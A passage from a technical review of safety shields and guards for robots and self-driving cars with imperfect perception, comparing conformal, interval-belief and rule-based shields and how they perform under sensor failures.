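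*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines such sets with an ordinary shield. The program first builds a shield for a robot that always knows its state. For every state and action, it calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the next few steps, assuming the best possible choices after that action. The shield permits the action if this probability is at most λ. While the robot drives, the perception network outputs a set of states, and the conformal shield allows an action only if the ordinary shield permits it in every state of the set. If the set contained "empty" and "box on the left", the conformal shield would block driving forward and allow a right turn.

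The team tested a simulated TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with a camera, as a stand-in for an aeroplane following the centre line of a taxiway. They divided the robot's sideways position into five ranges and its heading into three, which gives 15 states. They then placed the robot at random points on the taxiway, saved 5,500 images, and used 825 of them (15%) for calibration. At 99.5% coverage, the bound is the 822nd smallest of the 825 calibration scores, so a few of the worst images determine it.

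In each step the robot could go straight, turn left or turn right, and in the published model it carried out the intended command 90% of the time. The team did not drive the robot through these tests. They counted how often the network output each set in each true state and gave the resulting table to PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of every outcome in such a model. They varied three settings over runs of up to 30 steps:

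- the coverage of the predicted sets, at 95%, 99% or 99.5%
- the permitted risk λ, at 0.3, 0.2 or 0.1
- the choice among permitted actions, which was the worst one, a random one or the safest one.

Higher coverage led to fewer failures, meaning that the robot less often left the taxiway or turned too far. It also led to more stuck states, because a larger set of possible states is less likely to have an action that is safe in all of them. The team also calculated results for an ordinary shield that uses only the network's single best guess. That shield never got stuck, because it had at least one permitted action in every state. The conformal shield generally failed less often than the ordinary one. It completed more runs at 95% coverage but fewer at the higher settings, where it got stuck too often. Lowering λ also produced more stuck states, although at 95% coverage the increase was small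 and failures still fell.

In the published model, a small uncertainty about the robot's state can rule out every action. Suppose the robot is at the far left of the taxiway and the image leaves its heading unclear. If it is pointing left, going straight takes it off the taxiway and turning left rotates it too far, so it must turn right. If it is already pointing right, turning right rotates it too far, so no command is acceptable for both headings. Scarbro and colleagues count the run as over at this point. In practice, they note, the robot could take another picture, stop or alert an operator, so for a slow robot many of these stuck runs might only mean a delay.

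### What the conformal shield guarantees

Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound for a robot with perfect perception. If it starts in a safe state, never gets stuck and takes only permitted actions, the probability that it reaches an unsafe state within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)^n.

With λ = 0.1, the strictest setting in the study, the upper bound on the probability of failure is 10% after one step, 65% after ten and 96% after 30, which is almost no guarantee. Keeping the bound below 5% over 30 steps would require a λ of about 0.0017. A shield that looks further ahead when it assesses an action does not improve the bound. A two-state example in the paper fails at exactly the maximum rate, so no tighter bound can hold for every system, though real systems may do much better. The condition about stuck states also matters, since in another example a robot that sees perfectly is still almost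 certain to get stuck.

Scarbro and colleagues do not prove the guarantee for a robot with imperfect perception, the case the shield was designed for. Conformal prediction would supply the missing step if the calibration images showed the same mix of situations that the shielded robot meets, but they come from a robot without the shield. The shield blocks some actions, so the robot visits different positions and the mix changes. The team could collect new images with the shielded robot and recalibrate, but this would alter the predicted sets, and therefore the shield and the mix again. They propose repeating the procedure and leave open whether it would establish the guarantee. The guarantee they hope for would cover only one action at a time and would assume, optimistically, that perception is perfect afterwards.

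The same difficulty affects other uses of the method. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a guarantee may become invalid when the robots update their safety margins, because new margins change the robots' behaviour and therefore the distribution of errors. It modifies the calculation to account for this. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) claims a guarantee for perception and planning together that holds in new environments and despite changes caused by the robot's own behaviour.

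### Weighing states by their probability

A conformal shield treats every state in its set alike, whether the state is barely possible or nearly certain. It also builds each set from the current image alone, ignoring earlier ones. Even if the last ten images all showed the robot on the centre line, a single blurred image can produce a set that includes the taxiway's edge.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) keeps the probabilities and the history. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models a system whose true state the controller cannot see directly. The method again starts from a shield for perfect perception. The designer uses labelled data to count how often the network gives each output in each true state. Because the data are limited, the program turns each count into a confidence interval. For example, if the network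 never mistook a box for an empty corridor in 50 images, the 95% interval for that error would run from zero to about 7%. With 500 images, it would end at 0.7%.

The table has 256 intervals, one for each combination of 16 states and 16 possible outputs, and they all have to hold at once. For 95% confidence in the whole table, each interval needs a confidence of about 99.98%, which makes the intervals considerably wider.

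While the robot drives, the program tracks a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. In an ordinary update, the program works out where the last action has probably taken the robot, then multiplies the probability of each state by the chance of getting the current output in that state, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. When the error rates are intervals instead of exact values, the update gives a range of beliefs. The exact range soon becomes too complicated to compute, so the program stores only a lower and an upper limit for each state's probability. These limits contain every possible belief and some impossible ones, which can make the shield too cautious but never too permissive.

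For each action, the program then searches this range for the belief under which the action is least likely to be safe. The shield allows the action only if its probability of being safe under that belief is at least a threshold θ.

The paper works through an example with two states, which could stand for an empty corridor and a corridor with a box. The state does not change, and the probability that the corridor is empty lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The network now outputs "empty". It does so with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 if the corridor really is empty, and between 0.2 and 0.4 if there is a box. The lowest new probability of an empty corridor combines the lowest starting belief with the least favourable error rates:

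(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7/13 ≈ 0.54.

The most favourable values give 27/31, or about 0.87. If driving forward is safe only in an empty corridor, its score is 7/13, or about 0.54, so the shield passes the command at θ = 0.5 and blocks it at θ = 0.6. A shield that used the middle of every range would calculate 0.73 and pass the command at either threshold. If the next output is also "empty", the lowest probability rises to 0.67, and the interval shield then passes the command at θ = 0.6.

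The guarantee depends on the intervals containing the true error rates, which they do with the chosen confidence. If they do, the robot stays safe for H steps with a probability of at least (θγ)^H, where γ is the lowest probability that a permitted action keeps a robot with perfect perception in the safe region. In all the team's experiments γ was 1. Even then, with θ = 0.95, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is only 36%.

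### Failures and stuck runs on four benchmarks

Scarbro and Mangal tested the method on four simulated tasks:

- TaxiNet, the taxiing task, with 16 states, 16 network outputs and error rates from real taxiing images
- Obstacle, in which a robot crosses a grid of 7 by 7 cells, with 50 states but only three outputs
- CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, with 82 states and 82 outputs
- Refuel, a grid in which the robot must also avoid running out of fuel, with 344 states and 29 outputs.

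The comparison covered five shields. The interval shield uses the full range of beliefs. A version that needs less computation tracks 500 sampled beliefs and can miss the worst one. A third tracks a single belief based on the best estimate of each error rate, and a fourth uses only the current output. The fifth, an earlier design by Carr and colleagues, records which states are possible but not how probable they are. In each run, a trained policy proposed actions, and when a shield blocked one, the robot took a random permitted action instead.

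The table gives the percentage of runs that failed, followed by the percentage that got stuck. Each figure comes from 200 runs with error rates drawn at random from the intervals. Each shield that has a threshold uses the value that gave it the fewest failures.

| Benchmark | Interval shield | Sampled beliefs | Single belief | Current output only | Possible states only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
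| TaxiNet | 25.5 / 21.5 | 26.5 / 26.5 | 35.5 / 15.5 | 8.5 / 91.5 | 9 / 91 |
| Obstacle | 5.5 / 80.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 16 / 52.5 | 1 / 99 | 1 / 99 |
| CartPole | too slow | 0.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 |
| Refuel | too slow | 0 / 100 | 0 / 84 | 0 / 97.5 | too slow |

In CartPole, the network's output nearly identifies the state, so the choice of shield makes little difference. In TaxiNet and Obstacle, the shields with very low failure rates blocked almost every run. The interval shield failed less often than the single-belief shield, but more of its runs got stuck. In Refuel, the robot cannot tell from the network's outputs whether it has crashed or still has fuel. The shields there prevented all failures, but mostly by letting the robot do nothing.

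A stricter threshold did not make TaxiNet safe. At θ = 0.95, the strictest setting, the interval shield failed in 34% of runs. It failed in 27% when the team searched the intervals for the most harmful error rates and used those instead. At θ = 0.90, these failure rates were 25.5% and 33.5%. With 200 runs, each rate has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the results do not show that either threshold is better. Scarbro and Mangal attribute the remaining failures mainly to the task. One image often leaves several positions plausible, and the shield cannot recover information missing from the image.

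The order changes if the aim is to complete as many runs as possible. In TaxiNet, the single-belief shield then completed 63% of runs and the interval shield 53%. In Refuel, the shield that uses only the current output completed 97% at a threshold of 0.5, failed in 3% and never got stuck. Avoiding those failures would mean losing most of the completed runs, which might be worthwhile for an aircraft but probably not for a parcel robot.

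On TaxiNet, with perception data from the 2025 simulation, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5% at 99.5% coverage. At 95% coverage, it never got stuck but failed in 75% of runs. On the same data, the interval shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%, and the single-belief shield failed in 47% and got stuck in 15%. None of these shields would be fit for a real taxiway with this camera and network.

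The interval shield is also slow. In TaxiNet it took 83 ms per decision on a server processor, compared with 21 ms for the sampled beliefs and about 0.01 ms for the single belief. A robot that makes ten decisions a second would spend most of each cycle running the interval shield, even with a model of only 16 states.

### Probabilistic rules and hazard maps

The shields above turn probabilities into a yes or no for each action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) describes a shield that makes an unsafe action less likely instead of forbidding it. In AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023), Wen-Chi Yang explains the method with a self-driving car approaching a red light. The car's sensors give an 80% probability of an obstacle ahead. Under a written rule, accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9,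 so accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The probability of accelerating falls from 50% to 24%, and the probability that the next action is safe rises from 59% to 76%.

The shielded policy still accelerates about one time in four, so the rule is not a hard constraint. Its advantage is in training, because the calculation is smooth and a learning algorithm can therefore adjust the policy through the shield. In tests on Atari games, the resulting agent was safer and more successful than one with a conventional shield. A braking robot needs rules that look several steps ahead, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) notes that such rules are possible but can be cumbersome to write.

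Bethell, Gerasimou and Calinescu (2026), in *Learning to Navigate Under Imperfect Perception*, apply conformal prediction to maps. A network marks the dangerous areas in an image, and calibration limits how much danger it may miss. The map then assigns a cost to each area for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so this too is a soft constraint. In two tests based on satellite images, the method detected up to six times as much of the hazardous area as the comparison methods and reduced entries into such areas by up to about half. Bethell and colleagues also report that it remains robust when conditions change, but this claim rests on their experiments, because a conformal guarantee does not by itself extend to changed conditions. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) uses a similar idea for a ground robot, with a map that labels each one-metre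 cell as a person, car, truck, tree or free space. It includes tests in unfamiliar conditions to show where the method can fail.

### A failure that the calibration data lack

Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two ways in which conditions can change after calibration. First, a new policy or shield may take the robot to different places. If the network's error rate is the same throughout each state, this changes how often each state occurs but not how often the network misreads it, so the interval shield's error rates stay valid. But if the network makes more mistakes near the edge of a position range, a policy that keeps the robot near that edge will raise the rate. Second, the error rates themselves may change, as they do when the lens gets dirty. The guarantee still holds after a small change of this kind, but not once a rate leaves its interval.

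Suppose a designer calibrates a conformal shield for 95% coverage using images from the parcel robot's camera with a clean lens, and a label later sticks to the lens. The network now outputs "empty" with high confidence for every image. Whenever there is a box ahead, the predicted set contains only "empty" and leaves out the true state. The 95% coverage depends on a new score being equally likely to take any place in the ranking, but when the covered lens hides a box, the score is always near the top.

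A designer can allow for a limited change between calibration and use by making the sets larger. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a version that requires an upper limit on that change. For example, if no event becomes more than three percentage points more or less likely, sets calibrated for 98% coverage still reach 95%. A covered lens can lower coverage from 98% to almost nothing, and the only set large enough to allow for that contains every state, which would leave the shield permanently stuck.

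Adding images from a covered lens to the calibration data is not enough either. If these images make up 2% of the data, prediction sets with 95% coverage can miss the true state in every one of these images and still meet the target on average. The designer has to calibrate each condition separately and detect which one applies. Kim and Kim do something similar. Their program estimates visibility from the number of lidar returns and widens the margin as returns are lost. They limit their guarantee to obstacles in range and in plain view, because conformal prediction cannot certify an obstacle that the sensors did not perceive. They write that no finite margin is enough where a sensor is blind, so they add a thermal camera that sees through fog better than lidar.

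Conformal prediction can also help detect the failure. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) switches to a safe policy when the bound on the prediction error exceeds a set limit. In unfamiliar conditions, this switch worked better than a policy that had learned to use the bound. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets an alarm threshold from normal runs of a two-armed robot. Because those runs contain no failures, the guarantee limits false alarms but does not cover missed failures. Even the limit on false alarms isn't strict in practice, because successive readings resemble each other and the sensors drift. *REDACT* (2026), a method for walking robots, compares the predictions from different parts of a depth image and discards those that disagree with the rest. Its thresholds come from clean images,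 and it may miss a fault that shifts all the predictions together.

A failure can even increase the confidence of a shield that tracks beliefs. In the two-state example, each "empty" output multiplies the odds of an empty corridor by at least 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. If the box is in the way but the lens is covered and the network outputs "empty" regardless, five images raise the lowest probability of an empty corridor from 0.4 to 0.92. At ten images a second and θ = 0.9, the interval shield would let the robot drive forward after half a second.

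## How many collisions do shields prevent when no sensor failure is added?

It is hard to judge how a covered lens or a dead lidar affects a shield without knowing how well shields prevent collisions when all sensors work. Several recent studies tested the same policy with and without a shield and added no sensor failures. Most used simulation, where a shield can use exact distances that a real robot never has, so some of the results show the rule at its best.

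### People who cross the robot's path

*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) adds a shield to two policies that steer a simulated robot through buildings where people are walking. The first, PointNav, is a network with a memory of its recent actions, trained by reinforcement learning. The second is a smaller network without memory, trained to copy PointNav. At each step, each policy chooses to go forward, turn left, turn right or stop.

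A search program fitted the rule to recordings of robots that people had steered along pavements. The rule has 17 clauses, including a minimum clearance of 0.48 m in every direction and 0.5 m to a person ahead. The shield takes these distances directly from the simulator, so it has the exact position of every person, even behind the robot. It predicts the next five steps, assuming that people keep the same speed and direction. If the policy's action would break the rule and the predicted clearance falls below 1 m, the shield replaces that action with the one that has the largest safety margin.

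Each policy drove the same 1,839 episodes with and without the shield. The shield reduced the share of PointNav episodes that ended in a collision from 37.8% to 18.5%. In a separate evaluation, that share fell from 38.1% to 18.5%, and the success rate went from 58.7% to 57.6%, a change that could be due to chance. With the smaller network, the collision rate fell from 30.1% to 5.2% and the success rate stayed at about 32%.

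With the shield, collisions in which PointNav drove into a person in front of it, and could have avoided contact by stopping, fell by 82%, from 241 to 44. Collisions in which the person came from the side or from behind fell by only 35%, from 455 to 297.

When the person is already ahead, the shield only has to block "forward". Someone coming from the side is not in the way yet, so the shield has to predict that the two will meet. The prediction is wrong if the person turns or speeds up. The rule flagged only 52% of 1,696 contacts recorded without a shield, and it also flagged 22% of the moments with no contact.

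With the smaller network, collisions with crossing people fell by 76%, perhaps partly because its shield was stricter. When the shield replaces one of PointNav's actions, the network's memory no longer matches what the robot did, and its later choices get worse. The team therefore let the shield favour actions that PointNav ranked higher when the safety margins were similar. Without this change, the shield lowered PointNav's success rate by 4.3 percentage points.

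The simulator registers a collision only when something blocks the robot's own movement. It does not count a person walking into a standing robot, so the collision count favors any shield that stops the robot.

The team also shielded a simulated car steered by a vision-language model, using rules fitted to driving logs. Over the whole test, collisions fell from 14 to 4, red-light violations from 13 to 3, and completed routes from 32 to 30.

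### Successful runs that still hit things

Robots can also hit walls, and a run can count as a success even if the robot scraped along one. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) introduces VLN-SAFE, a benchmark that measures this for policies that follow written directions through simulated copies of real buildings, with no moving obstacles. The simulator records a contact whenever it shortens a forward step to keep the robot on the free floor. It does not model force or damage.

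Under the usual settings, a robot that drives into a wall at an angle slides along it. For six published policies, between 38.5% and 56.8% of successful runs included at least one contact. OmniNav had both the highest success rate (67.5%) and the highest share of successful runs with contact. When Pham and colleagues changed the setting so that a blocked robot stays where it is, OmniNav's success rate fell to 31.4%, and the other policies' rates fell by 12 to 28 percentage points. Some programs also undercount collisions because they infer one only when the robot fails to move. A sliding robot does move, so this test missed contact in 78% to 88% of the runs that had any.

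Pham and colleagues then tested which signals could predict a collision within the next three movements. They scored each signal from 0 to 1, where 1 means it ranks every decision leading to a collision above every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Signal | Score across the policies |
|---|---|
| Movement history | 0.86–0.98 |
| Clearance from depth cameras | 0.76–0.83 |
| The policy's own scores | 0.30–0.67 |

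Movement history does well because a robot that got stuck going forward from one spot will get stuck again if it repeats the attempt, and these policies often do. For one policy, ETP-R1, all 28,428 forward steps flagged by this signal ended in a collision. Depth can also predict the first contact in a new place, which history cannot, because it measures the space the robot is about to enter. The policy's scores rank its options against each other, probably by how well they fit the directions, so the right direction can score highly even when a door frame is in the way. Pham and colleagues add that the network may still encode the risk internally without the scores reflecting it.

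Their guard therefore ignores the scores. It vetoes a forward step if an earlier forward step from the same position and heading failed, or if the depth cameras show less than 5 cm of clearance at the end of the step. It then makes the smallest turn that opens a clear path, tries one step that way and returns control to the policy. The rule is weaker than a hard constraint because, after three depth vetoes in a row or twelve in one run, the guard lets further steps through even if the cameras show too little clearance. This limit keeps false alarms from trapping the robot.

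With sliding switched off, five policies ran the same 1,839 episodes with and without the guard. The table gives each figure without the guard, then with it.

| Policy | Success | Success without any contact | Blocked steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 50.5% / 57.4% | 29.1% / 39.2% | 18.1 / 3.2 |
| ETPNav | 41.5% / 52.2% | 28.3% / 37.9% | 21.1 / 3.0 |
| OmniNav | 31.4% / 60.7% | 16.2% / 27.0% | 18.7 / 7.1 |
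| StreamVLN | 27.7% / 50.1% | 22.8% / 29.7% | 201.5 / 6.8 |
| CMA | 12.1% / 24.7% | 9.3% / 12.7% | 299.8 / 6.3 |

Blocked steps fell by 62% to 98%, mostly because the robot stopped pushing against the same wall. But the number of separate contacts hardly changed for ETP-R1 (2.60 per run without the guard and 2.65 with it) and rose for three of the other policies. With sliding on, four policies succeeded about as often as before, and their contact-free successes rose by 4 to 12 points.

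With ETP-R1, the history veto alone produced the whole gain in success but did not increase contact-free runs. The depth veto alone produced the whole gain in contact-free runs but only about a third of the gain in success.

Pham and colleagues also replaced both signals with the simulator's own map of the free floor and left the rest of the guard unchanged. Blocked steps fell from 3.2 to 0.24 per run, and contact-free success rose from 39.2% to 61.3%. The distance measurement therefore causes most of the remaining contacts, even though the depth cameras were simulated, covered the full circle and had no fault. Some edges of the free floor have no visible surface, so a depth camera cannot measure them.

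### Radar for objects the camera network misses

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adds five rules to TFv6, a driving network that uses cameras, lidar and radar. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and steering at high speed. Each rule limits the throttle, brake or steering, and the guard sends the command closest to the network's own that respects all the limits.

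The obstacle rule requires a gap of

v²/(2a) − v_o²/(2a_o) + vδ,

where v and a are the car's speed and braking rate, v_o and a_o those of a vehicle ahead moving in the same direction, and δ is the delay before the brakes act. This is the stopping distance from the earlier examples, minus the distance the other vehicle needs to stop. At 10 m/s, with braking at 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 s, the car needs 12 m to a stationary object but only 5.6 m to a vehicle moving at 8 m/s. For oncoming traffic, the formula uses the closing speed and subtracts nothing.

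The guard gets its distances in two ways. The first combines the network's camera detections with speeds from the radar, but it finds only the kinds of object that the network has learned. The second treats any solid radar return as an obstacle. The guard uses whichever gives the stricter limit. Radar also picks up parked cars and roadside clutter, so the guard counts only objects close to the path that the network plans to drive. In one test, the network accelerated towards a wall painted to look like open road, and the radar method made the car brake. The driving network also uses the radar, so a radar fault would affect both the network and the guard.

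The main test, Fail2Drive, stages rare hazards with unfamiliar objects on 100 simulated routes, each driven three times.

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Routes completed cleanly | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Collisions with fixed objects | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Collisions with vehicles | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues report that their guard reduced collisions with pedestrians by up to 53%, from about 19 to 9 in 300 runs. Collisions with vehicles fell from about 14 to 10, which could easily be chance. The team ran the guarded car itself but took the figures without the guard from the benchmark's public leaderboard, so small differences between the two set-ups may have added to the effect. Time-outs rose by 5 to 8 percentage points with the guard.

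### Moving obstacles

In these studies, collisions with moving obstacles are the most likely to persist when a shield is used. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tested a shield for a robot arm whose policy turns images and instructions into movements. The shield reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3%. Task success hardly changed, at 62.9% without the shield and 61.4% with it.

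Crowds make the problem worse. Nukapotula and colleagues sent a robot through a simulated factory with up to 50 people walking in it, and checked its planned path against the same rule. With ten people, or about one per 120 m², the robot kept about 1 m away from everyone and hit nobody. Collisions began above about one person per 60 m², and with 50 people there were about 2.5 collisions per run.

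They also drove a real robot around an office with a simpler rule that made it replan whenever a person came within 1 m. The robot typically sent a new navigation goal 0.22 s later. It touched nobody in six complete runs, but the measured clearance once fell to 2.5 cm. The rule acted only after the person was inside the limit, so it left no room for reacting and braking.

### Obstacles outside the field of view

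The shield that used the simulator's positions could account for a person behind the robot, but a shield with one forward camera cannot. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with boxes, the robot that drove furthest with their avoidance method on had the widest camera view (170°), and the one that collided soonest had the narrowest (89.5°). A third robot, with a 120° view, drove 8.5 m, a distance between the other two. The robots also differed in other ways, but with a narrow view, a sharp turn can bring a box into the image when it is already close, so the method makes the robot turn on the spot first.

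In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a network to act as the shield. It takes three recent images from a forward camera, the robot's speed and the policy's command, and outputs a corrected command. It learned to copy a control barrier function that used exact positions from a simulator.

That barrier function ignored anyone who did not appear in the three images, because the network could not learn to react to a person it had no information about. The shield therefore did not learn to handle a person who approaches from behind. If a person has just left the view, the barrier function estimates their current position from their last known speed and adds a margin in case that speed has changed. Yoo and colleagues do not claim a probabilistic guarantee for this margin.

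Most commands need no correction, so a network can reach a low training error by passing every command unchanged. To counter this, the team also trained the network to tell from the images whether a person was in view.

### No safe action left

Some collisions and many stops happen because the shield has no acceptable commands left. In one of Nukapotula and colleagues' factory runs, a dense group of people left the robot with no permitted new path in the time available, and it collided.

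*Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) tested a barrier-function shield on a learned policy in a simulated crowd. With 20 obstacles, the shield reduced collisions from 19.4% to 10.8% of runs. Training the policy with a penalty for breaking the barrier condition, without a shield, reduced them only to 15.6%. The paper suggests two causes for the collisions that remained with the shield. The conditions for several obstacles can conflict when the robot's acceleration is limited, and a controller that acts at intervals can break a condition that has to hold at every moment.

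When the network planned a route into the oncoming lane, none of the commands the driving guard allowed would follow that route. The guard can reject the network's plan but cannot make a new one, so it stopped the car, and the run ended in a time-out instead of a collision.

### Do shields buy safety by halting the robot?

A shield could lower the collision rate merely by keeping the robot from finishing its task, and success rates alone don't show whether this happens. In two of the studies, every run ends in success, a collision or some other outcome, such as a time-out or a stop in the wrong place. The last column of the table gives the rate of these other outcomes, found by subtracting the success and collision rates from 100%. Each cell gives the figure without the shield, then with it.

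| Test | Collision | Success | Other ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nukapotula and colleagues, PointNav | 38.1% / 18.5% | 58.7% / 57.6% | 3.2% / 23.9% |
| Nukapotula and colleagues, smaller network | 30.1% / 5.2% | 32.1% / 32.7% | 37.8% / 62.1% |
| *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* | 19.4% / 10.8% | 80.6% / 89.2% | 0% / 0% |

On Nukapotula and colleagues' robots, the shield prevented many collisions, but almost none of the runs it saved from a collision reached the goal. The success rate stayed steady, which shows only that the shield did little harm to runs that would have succeeded anyway. Corsi and colleagues' lidar shield likewise prevented collisions on a real robot without raising its success rate. Failing to reach the goal is still better than hitting a person. In the crowd simulation, by contrast, the success rate rose by as much as the collision rate fell.

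Pham and colleagues' guard reduced time-outs, contrary to the charge that guards increase them. The share of runs that timed out fell from 52.9% to 1.1% with StreamVLN and from 62.8% to 11.1% with CMA. Without the guard, these robots spent much of their time pushing against walls, and the guard turned them towards open space. Its fallback action is a turn followed by a step, whereas the driving guard causes extra time-outs because it mostly slows the car down.

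Shield design matters even when the policy and the fallback stay the same. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compared three shields in a simulated corridor, where an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through at 3 m/s. The robot's top speed was only 1.5 m/s, but it could shelter in a side pocket. With two of the shields, it retreated to the pocket each time the obstacle approached and never reached the goal. With the third, called gatekeeper, it followed its ordinary controller on 87.5% of the steps and reached the goal. The test covered only five starting positions.

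A shield can also include a rule for ending long delays. In *PA-SaR* (2026), a search-and-rescue robot succeeded in 30% of simulated missions with a shield that replaced about 37% of the policy's commands. Success rose to 40% after the team added a rule that permanently handed control to a conventional planner once the robot had gone 40 steps without exploring any new area.

The scoring method determines how much a stop counts against a shield. Fail2Drive's driving score, which combines progress with penalties for infractions, rose by only 0.5 points with the guard, from 79.5 to 80.0, although clean completions rose by more than ten. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues attribute the small gain to the score treating a stalled car much like a crashed one, and argue that benchmarks should count cautious stops and collisions separately. Their argument seems right for a car waiting at a crossing, but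 less so for one stopped in a fast lane.

The guard's drawback is easiest to see where the policy already drives well. On Fail2Drive's routes with familiar objects, clean completions fell slightly with the guard, from 93.3% to 92.3%. On Bench2Drive, another set of familiar situations, they fell from 99.0% to 94.8%. The unguarded car failed on only one Bench2Drive route in a hundred, so the guard had almost no failures to prevent, and its caution led to about four more failures per hundred routes.

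## What have experiments with deliberately failed sensors found?

A shield that halves collisions when sensors work may do much less when a lidar is dead or a lens is covered. Sensor-failure tests measure this difference by deliberately removing, delaying or corrupting sensor data. Few published tests include a distance rule, and even fewer apply the failure to the data the rule uses.

### The comparison that would answer the question

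An experimenter has to vary three things: whether the shield is on, whether the sensor works, and whether a sensor failure affects the shield as well as the policy. The table shows invented collision rates for the parcel robot when its lidar misses boxes.

| | Lidar works | Failure reaches only the policy | Failure reaches policy and shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield off | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Shield on | 2% | 3% | 58% |

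With the shield off, the collision rate is the same whether the failure corrupts only the policy's input or the shield's input too, because the shield isn't running. With the shield on, an experiment that corrupted only the policy's input would find that the shield prevents 95% of collisions, while one that corrupted both inputs would find almost no benefit.

The test setup almost guarantees a figure as low as 3%. In simulation, a rule often takes its distances from the simulator, which stores the exact position of every box. Corrupting the policy's camera image or lidar scan doesn't change those distances, so the shield still blocks every command that would break the rule, however bad the policy's commands are. The remaining collisions have other causes, such as people stepping into the robot's path. If Nukapotula and colleagues had blacked out the PointNav policy's camera, for example,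 their shield would have worked as before.

A test like this shows what a shield could achieve with an independent channel that never fails, and how often a blind robot gets stuck, but not how a shield behaves when it receives bad distance data. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety methods for systems that plan with learned models of their surroundings, therefore recommends that researchers report which sensors a safety filter depends on, along with its delay, false alarms, safety margins and effect on the task.

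The scoring needs a separate source of distances too. If the test program measured clearance with the failed lidar, the results would omit the same box that the lidar missed. Each condition should use the same episodes, so that the effect of easier rooms isn't mistaken for the effect of the shield. Repeated runs show how small a difference is worth taking seriously. In five evaluations of PointNav without a shield, Nukapotula and colleagues measured an average collision rate of 38.34%, with a spread of 0.19 percentage points.

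### Errors injected into a braking rule

In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) tested two safety rules on simulated cars. One brakes hard when the estimated time to collision (distance divided by closing speed) falls below 1.2 s. The other, an adaptive cruise control, keeps the car at least 1.8 s behind the vehicle ahead. Both rules get the positions and speeds of other vehicles from a lidar detector and a tracking program. The team altered the detector's output to imitate how objects designed to fool a lidar would affect it, so every error reached the rules.

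| Injected error | Result |
|---|---|
| Car ahead missing for more than 0.4 s | collisions in 27.3% of highway runs |
| Phantom obstacle | emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs |
| Distance overstated by 20% | highway braking 0.5 s late on average |
| Detection switching on and off | repeated braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs |

With normal perception, the cars had no collisions on the highway. When the system lost sight of the car ahead and then detected it again, braking started 0.6 s late on average, and a car at 100 km/h covers 17 m in that time. Ganiuly and colleagues attribute the delay to the controller treating the returning car as a new object and restarting its estimate of the danger. Continuing to treat the car as present for a second after losing it might have prevented some of the collisions that followed such losses.

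The team also tried three safeguards that change only the controller. The first reduces speed when detections become unstable, which lowered the highway collision rate from 27.3% to 9.4% and lengthened journeys by 6.8%. The second ignores an obstacle until it has appeared in three frames in a row, which cut false emergency braking by 63.7%. It also delays braking for real cars, and the study gives no collision rate for this safeguard alone. The third limits how abruptly the braking command can change. All three together reduced collisions across all scenarios by 68.9%.

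These results show that a correctly programmed rule can cause a crash when its input is wrong for less than a second. They don't show how many crashes the rule still prevented, because the team never ran the cars without it. The cars also weren't driven by a learned policy. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Ganiuly and colleagues do not name their simulator, and they report emergency braking in 6.1% of normal runs, although the brakes trigger below 1.2 s and the shortest time to collision in those runs was 1.6 s. The estimated times may have been shorter than the true ones, but they do not explain the difference.

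### Command fusion under lidar errors

Elgouhary and El-Wakeel tested a learned policy together with a distance rule. Their simulated race car has two conventional controllers. One follows a stored racing line, and the other steers towards open space in the lidar scan. A network trained by reinforcement learning outputs a number α between 0 and 1, and the car executes the mixture

(1 − α) × racing-line command + α × open-space command.

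If the first controller steers straight ahead, the second steers 0.4 radians to the left, and α is 0.25, the car steers 0.1 radians to the left. A safety monitor then replaces this command with a stop if the clearance ahead is below a minimum or the input data are too old.

The car had to overtake a slower one on a track it had not trained on. A separate program damaged the lidar scans with the noise, 200 ms delay and 30% rate of repeated scans described earlier. It also added the false 0.10 m readings to 0%, 20% or 40% of the scans. The team ran 30 overtaking attempts at each rate.

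They compared the fused controller with one that predicts 0.8 s of driving for several steering angles and rejects or heavily penalizes any path on which the lidar shows less than 0.55 m of clearance. With clean scans, the fused controller overtook in all ten attempts, and the predictive controller overtook in nine and timed out in one. Neither had a collision.

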